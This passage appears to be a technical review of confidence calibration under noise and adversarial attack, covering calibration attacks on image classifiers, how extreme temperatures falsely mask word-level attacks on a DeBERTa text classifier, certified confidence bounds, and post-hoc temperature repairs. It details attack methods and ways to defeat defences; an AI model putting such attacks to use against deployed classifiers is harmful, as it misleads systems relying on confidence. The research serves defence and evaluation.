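Using a second model to check the first model's answers helped only while the attacker had no access to the checker. The checker's average AUC was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images designed to fool the first model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the checker's scores, and to 0.29 with full access.

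These results apply to an attacker who controls the image and has full access to the answering model, as when its weights are public. The attacker had to compute the changes separately for each image, and the changes did not transfer well between models. JPEG compression also shrank the range over which the attack could move confidence by a quarter to two thirds.

### Calibration attacks and defences

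In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied how far such attacks can raise the ECE. Of the four attacks they tested, one lowers confidence, one raises it, one moves it to a random level, and the "maximum miscalibration" attack lowers it on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the ECE when the attacker could only query the network. Accuracy stayed the same.

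| Network and dataset | Accuracy | ECE before | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 |
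| ViT, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 |

The attacks were highly effective even with a limit of 0.05 or less per pixel, about 13 of 255 brightness levels on the usual 0-to-1 scale. On CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack needed a median of about 42 queries per image against the ResNet-50.

Raising confidence did little harm to the ECE in this table and lowered it in four of the six cases. A network with confidence near 1 everywhere has an ECE close to its error rate, which is small for an accurate network. The attack would still make a rejection threshold less effective. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet-50's mean confidence to 0.996, so at most 4% of inputs could have had a confidence below 0.9. The network was wrong on 11.9% of inputs, so a threshold of 0.9 would have caught at most about a third of its errors.

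With accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, the largest possible ECE is $1 - q/K$, reached when every right answer has a confidence of $1/K$ and every wrong one has a confidence of 1. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 this is 0.991, well above the measured 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of attack steps. The attack's objective probably matters more, because the attack stops lowering confidence once the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities, which can be close to 1/2 each.

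They also tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are the results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Spline calibration (fits a flexible curve) | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Training on label attacks | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
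| Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling made the attacked ResNet-50 slightly worse. The network was overconfident on clean images, so its fitted temperature was probably above 1. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and the attack had already made the network underconfident on correct answers. The ViT was underconfident on all three clean datasets, and scaling slightly reduced its error under attack, from 0.616 to 0.568 on CIFAR-100.

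No other temperature would have solved the problem. With two classes, the slope of the log loss at $\beta = 1/T = 0$ is proportional to the total margin of the wrong predictions minus the total margin of the right ones. Suppose an attack leaves 90 right answers with margins of 0.1 and 10 wrong answers with margins of 8. The wrong answers' margins total 80 and the right answers' total 9, so the slope is positive. Since the loss is convex, it rises for all $\beta > 0$, so the best temperature is infinite and gives every answer a confidence of 1/2.

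Obadinma and colleagues' compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack. It moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that an accurate network should usually be confident. But it appears to leave the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so wrong answers would still rank above right ones and a confidence threshold would still accept the wrong inputs.

The attacks were also harder to detect than attacks on the label. One detector, SpectralDefense, had an AUC of 1.00 for the original label attack on CIFAR-100 but only 0.52 for the version that raised confidence. Kalita and Singh note that detectors often fail once the attacker knows how they work, so a good result against a fixed attack may not last.

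### How an extreme temperature hides weaknesses

AAA, the other defence that did well, alters the network's outputs to mislead attackers who search for adversarial inputs by querying it. Such a defence can make an attack fail without making the network more robust. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that an extreme temperature can have the same effect on attacks that try to change the predicted label.

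These attacks make small changes to a text and keep the ones that lower confidence in the predicted class. Suppose a change reduces a two-class margin from 4 to 3.8. At $T = 1$, the confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.978, so the attacker can tell that the change helped. At $T = 0.05$, the scaled margin falls from 80 to 76, but in 32-bit arithmetic both confidences round to exactly 1, so the attacker cannot tell which change to keep. A very high temperature has a similar effect because every confidence is close to $1/K$.

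Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives its accuracy on reviews altered by three attacks. "Recalibrated" means the attacker first fitted a new temperature on clean labelled reviews.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Very low temperature | Very low temperature, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (changes words) | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
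| PWWS (changes words) | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug (changes characters) | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

Recalibration removes the apparent robustness because temperature never changes the predicted label. Any altered review that fools the recalibrated copy also fools the original. The attacker can search on the copy, where confidence responds to each change, and then submit the result to the original. This requires access to the logits.

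A very high temperature gave much less apparent protection, with 21.0% accuracy under TextFooler. Recalibration did not remove this protection, but searching directly for the temperature that made the attack most successful returned accuracy to 17.8%. Raina and colleagues suggest that fitting a temperature below 1 is harder because the range of possible values is narrower. The log loss is convex in $1/T$ whether $T$ is above or below 1, so their optimiser more likely took steps too large for the tiny temperature required.

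The illusion of robustness can also arise by accident. One adversarial training method rescaled gradients in a way that made the model extremely overconfident. The model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack appeared to be 56.5% but fell to 18.4% after recalibration. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the temperature in every test of robustness.

Training at a high temperature did produce a smaller but real gain. Training at $T = 200$ tends to push the network's logits further apart, and recalibration can't undo this. With recalibration applied, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by one point.

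### Certified bounds on confidence

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate instead gives a guarantee for every change to the input up to a stated size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes how randomized smoothing, the usual method for large networks, works.

1. Make many copies of the input, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and record the network's predictions.
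2. Use the most common class as the prediction.
3. From the counts, compute a lower limit $p$ on the probability of that class under the noise.
4. If $p > 1/2$, no change shorter than $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the smoothed prediction.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is 0.58. The formula inverts the earlier one for random flips. For a linear boundary at distance $D$, noise leaves a label unchanged with probability $p = \Phi(D/\sigma)$, so $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ equals $D$. By the theorem, the same radius is safe for a boundary of any shape. Because $p$ comes from a sample, the certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

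Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, extended this to confidence, averaged over the noisy copies. Their method gives a radius within which that average stays above a chosen threshold. In the simplest bound, if the average probability of a class is $c$, then after any change of length up to $R$ it lies between

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(c) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(c) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

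Kumar and colleagues obtain larger radii by using the whole distribution of scores across the copies.

This bound can protect a rejection threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, $\sigma = 0.5$, and an attacker may have changed the input by up to $R = 0.25$. If the system answers only when the lower bound is above 0.9, the original input's confidence must also have been above 0.9. This effectively raises the threshold to 0.963, so the system rejects more clean inputs. The bound also does not show that a confidence of 0.9 was justified.

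### Certified bounds on calibration

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over a whole dataset, so it needs a separate bound. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the calibration error of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 3.7% to 47.2% by changing each pixel by at most 2/255, without changing any labels.

Their certificate assumes that smoothing has fixed each label and put limits on each confidence. The top-class Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, is then worst when every right answer takes its lower limit and every wrong answer takes its upper limit. For example, a right answer with confidence 0.9 and a lower limit of 0.8 would have a squared gap of 0.04 instead of 0.01.

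The worst-case ECE is harder to find because changing a confidence can also move the input to another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically and call the result an approximate certificate. The reported figure isn't a guaranteed upper bound, because it is too low if the search misses the true maximum. The table gives CIFAR-10 figures for networks within 3 points of the best certified accuracy. Calibration training here means further training on examples chosen to damage calibration.

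| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, label-attack training | Worst-case ECE, best calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, which is beyond the largest radius in the table. A perturbation of length 0.05, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by less than a quarter of one brightness level. Certification also takes a lot of computation, since Emde and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

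*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on calibration error that works on any differentiable classifier without smoothing. For each confidence bin, it adds the calibration error on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and $LR$, where $L$ is the steepest gradient of confidence measured at any image in the bin and $R$ is the perturbation radius. With 100 images in a bin, the sampling allowance alone is 0.14.

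This is an estimate, not a strict certificate, because the gradient at an image may change within the radius. Suppose a two-class input has a margin of 7 and a change of length $R$ can move the margin by 10. At $T = 1$ the confidence is 0.999 and its curve is almost flat, so the gradient predicts a change of at most 0.009. But the attacker can lower the confidence to 0.5 or flip the label. The sampling allowance doesn't cover flipped labels either.

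Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image tasks with $R = 0.1$. On the eight tasks whose test images resembled the validation images, the bound held for 90% to 99% of bins. For the two smaller vision transformers, it differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, so it was often too loose to be useful. On the three tasks with a shift between validation and test images, the bound for a ResNet-18 held for only 23% to 57% of bins. Like a fitted temperature, the bound depends on clean images that resemble those the system will receive.

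## Repairs and what each one needs to know

A temperature fitted on clean data contains no information about noise, so a repair has to get that information from somewhere else. An engineer may know in advance which perturbations to expect, may have samples of the new data, or may find a signal in each input as it arrives. (Ensembles, CEDA and ACET are a different kind of remedy, because an engineer must choose them before training. Homogenizing maps can come after training, but they use the same logits as temperature scaling.)

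### Why no fixed temperature serves both clean and noisy inputs

If the temperature that minimises log loss differs between clean and noisy inputs, no fixed $T$ is optimal for both. Because the loss is convex in $1/T$, a temperature fitted to a mixture of the two lies between their optimal temperatures and is optimal for neither.

Suppose a two-class network gives every input a margin of 4, and is right on 95% of clean inputs and 70% of noisy ones. Calibrating the clean inputs alone takes a temperature of 1.36, and calibrating the noisy ones alone takes 4.72. On an equal mixture the network is right 82.5% of the time, so the fit gives $T \approx 2.58$ and every input gets a confidence of 0.825. That is 12.5 points too low for the clean inputs and 12.5 points too high for the noisy ones. The ECE is still zero, because all the inputs share one bin and the errors cancel. With a confidence threshold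 of 0.9, the system should answer the clean inputs and reject the noisy ones, but at this temperature it rejects everything.

No other function of the logits would do better here, because the logits are the same for both kinds of input.

### Fitting on noise made in advance

An engineer who expects noise can add it to labelled images and fit the temperature on those noisy images, since the labels stay correct. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) does this with independent Gaussian noise on every pixel.

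1. Measure the accuracy on clean validation images, and choose ten accuracy levels evenly spaced from there down to chance, $1/K$ for $K$ classes.
2. For each level, search for the noise variance that lowers the accuracy on the validation images to that level.
3. Pool the ten noisy copies of the validation set, keeping the original labels.
4. Fit $T$ on the pool by minimising the log loss as usual.

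For a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 91%, the accuracy levels are 91%, 82%, 73% and so on down to 10%. The network is right on only about half of the pooled images, so the fitted temperature suits much noisier data than most systems receive.

Tomani and colleagues tested the result on shifts that were not used in the fit. For CIFAR-10 these were rotations, shears, translations and zooms, and for ImageNet they were corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. The table gives the average ECE for six of the 11 networks. The last column shows the results when temperature scaling is replaced with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function.

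| Dataset and network | Unscaled | $T$ fitted on clean images | $T$ fitted on noise | Isotonic, fitted on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNetB7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
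| ImageNet, Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.101 |

Fitting on noise lowered the ECE of temperature scaling for nine of the 11 networks, and by more than half for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50. It doubled the ECE for the ImageNet VGG19. That network was fairly well calibrated under the test corruptions without scaling, so a temperature fitted to strong noise probably made it underconfident.

The temperature fitted on clean images raised EfficientNetB7's ECE from 0.092 to 0.135, most likely because the network was underconfident on those images and the fitted temperature was below 1. Fitting on noisy images avoids this problem because they include some on which the network is overconfident.

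On ImageNet images with little or no corruption, the noise-fitted temperature left the ECE about as high as no scaling did, while the standard fit made it very low. The averages in the table partly hide this because Tomani and colleagues pooled all ten strengths of each shift before computing the ECE. Underconfidence at low strengths could therefore cancel overconfidence at high ones, as in the example with a margin of 4.

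*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* attributes this drawback to temperature scaling having only one parameter, and its results for isotonic regression support that explanation. Fitted on the same noisy images, isotonic regression stayed well calibrated on clean ImageNet images and under strong corruption. A flexible curve can do this if clean and noisy images tend to have different confidences, because it can adjust each range of confidence differently. But isotonic regression can change the predicted class, and with a small validation set it lowered accuracy substantially. The appendix also reports log loss, which was lower with the noise-fitted temperature than with noise-fitted isotonic regression on all 11 networks. On the ImageNet ResNet50, the log loss was 2.81 without scaling, 2.65 with the temperature and 2.93 with isotonic regression.

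Gaussian noise pushes images off the data manifold and rotations mostly don't, so it is surprising that fitting on the noise helps with rotations. The spread of accuracy levels may matter more than the kind of corruption. When Tomani and colleagues fitted the CIFAR-10 VGG19 on speckle noise, blur, spatter and altered saturation, the ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.053 after fitting on Gaussian noise and 0.158 after fitting on clean images. They conclude that Gaussian noise represents shifts in general. But the four other corruptions probably did not lower accuracy in even steps to chance, so the comparison changed both the kind of corruption and the spread of accuracy levels.

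They did not test perturbations chosen by an attacker. This repair would fail against an attack that raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones, because no temperature can correct both.

### Matching a new batch to a corrupted one

Samples of the new data, even without labels, can show how strong the shift is. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, estimate it from the network's average confidence. They corrupt the labelled held-out images at five strengths, which together with the clean images gives six sets. For each set $j$ they store the average confidence $\bar c_j$ and the fitted temperature $T_j$. When an unlabelled batch with average confidence $\bar c$ arrives, the system uses

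$$T = T_i, \qquad i = \arg\min_j |\bar c - \bar c_j|.$$

They corrupted the images with pixelation and report that the choice of corruption made little difference. About 100 new images are enough to estimate $\bar c$.

On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, the ECE was 22.3% without scaling, 16.1% with ordinary temperature scaling and 10.7% with matching. A single temperature fitted on all six sets together gave 15.9%. Almost all of matching's improvement over ordinary scaling therefore came from choosing a temperature for the batch rather than from including corrupted images in the fit.

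Matching assumes that two batches with the same average confidence need the same temperature. This assumption fails in the two-class example from the section on small noise, where the noise cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.65 without changing the average confidence. Matching would treat the noisy batch as clean and use a temperature of 2, although the batch needed about 11.6. Surrogate sets made with exactly the same noise wouldn't help, because average confidence fell and then rose as the noise grew, so the same value occurred at two noise levels.

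Something similar seems to have happened on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects shown as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Salvador and colleagues trained networks on one style and tested them on another. Averaged over the 12 pairs of styles, matching had an ECE of 14.3%, slightly worse than the 13.9% of ordinary temperature scaling. On four of the pairs, the two methods had the same ECE to two decimal places, as we would expect if matching had chosen the clean set. On one of these, art to clip art, both had an ECE of 28.1%.

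The training method may explain this. These networks also trained on unlabelled images in the new style, with a loss that made the two styles hard to tell apart from the networks' features. This probably made their confidences on the new style resemble those on the original style, even where the networks were often wrong.

Matching also chooses one temperature for a whole batch, so it has the same problem as any fixed temperature when half the images are noisy. Salvador and colleagues tested corruptions, drawings and changes of style, but not attacks. An attacker could make a shifted batch match the clean set by raising its average confidence.

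### Learning from several labelled conditions

An engineer with labelled data from several conditions can learn how the needed temperature depends on the input. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, call each condition a domain, such as one kind of corruption at one strength or the images from one hospital.

1. Fit a separate temperature $T_k$ on the labelled images of each domain $k$.
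2. Compute the network's last internal features $\psi(x)$ for every image, and find the weights $\theta$ that minimise the total of $(\theta \cdot \psi(x) - T_k)^2$ over all the images.
3. Give each new image the temperature $T(x) = \theta \cdot \psi(x)$.

Using the system does not require knowing which domain a new image comes from. The table gives the average ECE of a ResNet-50 on domains left out of the fit.

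| Data | Unscaled | One temperature, fitted on all domains | Multi-domain scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Microscope images of cells | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Photographs of landmarks | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

A single pooled temperature can make calibration worse. For another network on corrupted ImageNet, it raised the ECE on new domains from 6.3% to 6.5%, while multi-domain scaling lowered it to 4.3%. Yu and colleagues also show that a good pooled result can mislead, because predictions scaled with the pooled temperature looked well calibrated over all the corrupted images together but not on those with the strongest Gaussian noise.

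Their theory assumes that a new domain resembles some mixture of the old ones. The error on the new domain is then at most a weighted average of the errors on the old ones, plus terms for the distance between the domains and for limited data. ImageNet was a mild test of this assumption, because the fit used clean images and corruption strengths 1 and 5, and the test used strengths 2, 3 and 4, so every tested strength lay between two fitted ones. The microscope images are better evidence, because the new domains were separate laboratory experiments.

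Far from all the fitted domains, the linear formula can keep confidence from approaching 1, which a fixed temperature can't. In a ReLU network, the last features eventually grow linearly as an input moves away along a ray, and so do the logits. If $\theta \cdot \psi(x)$ also grows, the temperature rises in proportion to the logits and the confidence levels off below 1. But the formula can also make $T(x)$ negative, which reverses the order of the classes, so the system predicts the least likely one. A system that uses this method should therefore set a minimum temperature. None of the three datasets contains inputs this far away, so neither outcome has been tested.

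### Making a confidence mean the same thing in both domains

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, ask exactly when a model stays calibrated under covariate shift. Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the true probability that the prediction for a given input is right. Accuracy at confidence $s$ is the average of that probability over all inputs that get confidence $s$, so it stays the same if and only if this average is the same for the new mix as for the old one.

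Suppose that on clean data, 80% of the inputs with confidence 0.9 are easy and 20% are hard, and the model has a 98% chance of being right on an easy input and a 60% chance on a hard one. Its accuracy on these inputs is 90.4%, so the confidence is nearly correct. If noise changes the mix to half easy and half hard, the accuracy at the same confidence falls to 79%. Replacing easy inputs with other equally easy inputs would not harm calibration, however different the new inputs looked.

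Their loss penalises the difference between the two averages. It sorts the old and new inputs into bins by predicted probabilities and computes

$$L = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl\lVert \hat p_j^{\text{old}} - \hat p_j^{\text{new}} \bigr\rVert,$$

where $n_j/n$ is the share of new inputs in bin $j$, and the two vectors are the average class probabilities of the old and new inputs in that bin. Training minimises this together with the usual log loss. The method therefore changes the network, and in the digit experiments accuracy moved by between −1.2 and +2.1 percentage points.

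The hardest test was to train on two sets of handwritten digits and then apply the model to photographs of house numbers. The results below are for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

| Method | ECE on house numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 61.3% |
| Earlier method based on robust learning | 23.7% |
| Expectation-consistency loss | 21.5% |
| Calibration loss with house-number labels | 1.0% |

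The loss removed about two-thirds of the error, but an earlier method did nearly as well. Comparing the loss with training with labels shows how much more error could be removed.

The method depends on estimates of the true class probabilities on the new inputs, which have no labels. Dong and colleagues get these estimates from an extra output layer, trained on the old labels and the network's features. If that layer is overconfident on the new inputs, the averages can agree while both are wrong. Strong noise could cause this, because it degrades the features that the original output and the extra layer share. Their experiments covered digits, changes of artistic style and sketches, but not added noise.

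### An audit of language-model judges

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that every repair that uses unlabelled data must make an assumption. Suppose all the new inputs are identical, and the model's predictions on them are right 25% of the time in one scenario and 75% of the time in another. The labelled old data and the unlabelled new data are the same in both scenarios, so any procedure reports the same confidence $q$ in both. That confidence must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

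This argument also applies to covariate shift when the new inputs lie outside the old data, because the old labels then don't constrain accuracy on the new inputs. Tomani and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise to labelled photographs, which gives them new labelled examples because noise leaves a photograph's label unchanged.

Afrin and Shihab then measured how well corrections carry over between tasks. Eight small open language models acted as judges, stating the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight tasks that included mathematics, code and summarisation. For each judge, they tested every move from one task (the old task) to another (the new task), which gave 448 moves in total. Most of the corrections used labels only from tasks other than the new one, but the last in the table used 16 labels from the new task. The table gives the average Brier score,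 here the squared error of the single stated probability, and the share of moves in which the correction made this score worse.

| Correction | Brier score | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature from the old task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from the old task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, reweighted towards the new task | 0.362 | 34% |
| One temperature from all the other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
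| Temperature from 16 labels on the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

The 16 labels gave the best score and did harm least often. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a few labels are better used to refit the temperature than to check whether the old correction still works. Their check detected 13% of harmful moves even with 1,024 labels.

The result is less impressive when compared with a judge that always answers 0.5, which the table omits. That judge would have a Brier score of 0.25. The old task's temperature gave a worse score, and the temperature fitted on the 16 labels gave one only slightly better. These judges were badly overconfident and poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so most of the gain came from pushing every score towards 0.5. The AUC stayed at 0.611 because a temperature can't change the ranking here.

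Sixteen labels also give only a rough estimate of the temperature. If a network is right on 70% of noisy inputs, its accuracy on a sample of 16 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. When all the margins are equal, the fitted confidence equals the sample accuracy, so it could easily be 0.56 or 0.81. With 400 labels, the standard error is 2.3 points.

The reweighted correction tests a popular idea. Under covariate shift, the expected loss on new data equals the expected loss on old data with each example weighted by

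$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Reweighting is exact only if every kind of new input also occurs among the old ones. In an artificial test that met this condition, it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as the true weights did. It changed nothing on the real tasks. A simple classifier could tell the questions of two tasks apart almost perfectly, so no old examples were similar enough to the new ones to receive a high weight.

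Images have the same problem. On ImageNet-Sketch, Salvador and colleagues found that two reweighting methods raised the ECE from 22.3% to 38.8% and 52.2%. Pixel noise should be at least as difficult, because a set of clean photographs contains no noisy ones to reweight.

A better probability score didn't always lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer when the judge's score was at least 0.5, and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, compared with 0.5 for abstaining every time. Platt scaling adds an offset, which can push many scores across the threshold at once. Temperature scaling can't cause this problem, because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it.

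### A temperature for each input

The remaining repairs compute a temperature from the input itself. With two classes, choosing the temperature of an input with margin $m$ is the same as choosing its confidence $c$, because

$$T = \frac{m}{\log\frac{c}{1-c}}.$$

For a margin of 4, scaling can produce any confidence between 0.5 and 1, and a confidence of 0.7 requires $T = 4.72$. The formula therefore no longer limits what scaling can do. The benefit now depends on whether the signal that sets $T$ helps predict which answers are right, beyond what the logits already show.

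Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, take the signal from the network's last internal features. They train a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each feature vector into a short code $z$ and learns to reconstruct the features from it. The codes of each class gather around their own Gaussian distribution. A small network $g$ then turns the log densities of $z$ under the $K$ Gaussians into a temperature:

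$$T(x) = g\bigl(\log p(z \mid 1), \dots, \log p(z \mid K)\bigr).$$

An image whose code lies far from every class centre should get a high temperature. Joy and colleagues train both parts on held-out clean images by minimising the log loss. For a single image, this loss is lowest as $T$ approaches zero if the prediction is right and, with two classes, as $T$ approaches infinity if it is wrong, so the small network is learning to detect errors.

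The table gives the ECE of networks trained with the usual log loss.

| Images and network | Unscaled | One temperature | Temperature per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 3.75% | 1.41% | 1.13% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 18.48% | 12.72% | 10.86% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 15.70% | 12.19% | 12.03% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 24.27% | 11.78% | 11.69% |

The only sizeable gain under corruption is 1.86 points, about as much as the ECE varied between training runs. The ResNet50 was also scored on how fast its accuracy rises as it rejects its least confident inputs. On CIFAR-100, this score rose from 93.6 with one temperature to 94.0 with a temperature per image, but the unscaled network already scored 93.96.

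The features contain more information than the logits. A network with 2,048 final features and ten classes has at least 2,038 independent directions in which the features can vary without changing any logit. Some of this variation may reveal noise. But the small network was trained only on clean images, so it could learn which clean images are difficult but not how noise affects accuracy. This would explain why the gains on corrupted images are modest. The tests covered synthetic corruptions and a set of harder natural photographs, but no attacks.

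### Temperatures from earlier layers

Noise may leave clearer traces in earlier layers, before the network discards what it doesn't need for classification. Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, in *ATS*, compute the average positive activation of each of $L$ layers and compare it with the values on training images. If a fraction $F_l$ of the training images have a lower average in layer $l$, then

$$p_l = 2\min(F_l,\, 1-F_l), \qquad T(x) = -2\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_l.$$

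An image with typical activations has values of $p_l$ spread between 0 and 1. An image with unusually high or low activations has values close to 0, which makes the temperature large.

They used this to detect foreign images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of foreign images that also passed.

| Foreign images | Ordinary confidence | With layer-based temperature |
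|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.2% | 28.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 81.6% | 6.2% |
| Textures | 85.3% | 56.0% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 82.3% | 87.0% |

For the first three sets, the earlier layers clearly contain information that the logits lack, but using those layers made detection slightly worse on scenes. As with CEDA and ACET, foreign images that share the statistics of the training images are the hardest to recognise.

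These temperatures can't serve as a calibration method without further work. On the training images, each $p_l$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $-2\log p_l$ averages 2 and the temperature averages $2L$. With ten layers, the average temperature is 20, which would reduce the confidence for the logits (4, 1, 0) from 0.936 to 0.37 even on an ordinary image.

Even if the temperatures were rescaled to a sensible average, the formula could raise the temperature when it should lower it. If noise weakens a network's response, as Kang and colleagues found in later layers, the activations become unusually low and the formula raises the temperature. But the smaller logits already lower confidence, so the temperature needed may fall. Krumpl and colleagues measured detection of foreign images, not calibration on noisy ones, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

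### Temperatures from fragility

Another possible signal is how easily a prediction changes when parts of the input are missing. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) studies tabular data, such as credit records, in which a whole group of fields can be absent, late or wrong. The method replaces groups of fields with neutral values, starting with the group whose removal lowers the margin most, and records three quantities.

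- $A$ is the average share of the margin lost along the way.
- $k$ is the number of groups removed before the label flips, or one more than the number tried if it never does.
- $\lambda_q$ is the severity at which partial damage of type $q$ first flips the label.

With $Q$ types of damage, the fragility score $F$ and the temperature are

$$u = \frac{1}{3}\left(A + \frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \frac{1}{\lambda_q}\right), \qquad F = 1 - e^{-u}, \qquad T(x) = T_0 + \eta\,\text{Norm}(F(x)).$$

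A type of damage that never flips the label adds nothing to the sum. $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature, and $\eta$ sets how strongly fragility raises it. A prediction that flips after one removal, loses 60% of its margin on average, and flips at half severity under the only type of damage has $u = 1.2$ and $F = 0.70$. One that survives five removals, loses 10% of its margin, and never flips has $F = 0.09$. With $T_0 = 1.5$, $\eta = 1$ and normalised scores of 1 for the fragile prediction and 0 for the stable one, a margin of 4 gives confidences of 0.83 and 0.94, respectively.

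Across seven datasets, $F$ identified brittle predictions among the confident ones with an AUC of 0.915, 0.405 higher than the best rival score. A prediction counts as brittle if random masking, dropout or noise flips it. Confidence was unlikely to do well on this test because every prediction in it was already confident. Running the model on altered inputs provides information that the original output doesn't.

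But a brittle prediction isn't necessarily wrong. The score and the test both measure whether damage to the fields changes the predicted label, while calibration depends on whether that label is right. Kalita and Singh's networks for retinal scans made many errors that stayed the same under small changes to the image, and a temperature based on fragility would leave confidence in those errors high. The seven datasets are all tables, so the results don't show whether the score works on images with noise in every pixel.

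### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation runs the network on several altered copies of an input, such as slightly rotated or blurred ones, and averages the probabilities. It can be combined with temperature scaling, but the result depends on which is applied first.

Averaging the probabilities from several copies of an input never gives a confidence above the copies' average confidence, and gives a lower one whenever the copies disagree about the label. Suppose four copies of a two-class input have margins of 8, 6, −2 and 4, where a negative margin means that the other class is ahead. At $T = 2$ the first class gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88. Their average is 0.77, while the average confidence of the four predictions is 0.89. If the network was calibrated on single images and averaging leaves its accuracy unchanged, the averaged predictions are underconfident.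 An engineer should therefore fit the temperature after averaging, using the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as logits.

Leaving out this last step can seem to work on noisy data, because the extra underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence that noise causes. But the model is then underconfident on clean inputs, as it is when the engineer fits the temperature on noise.

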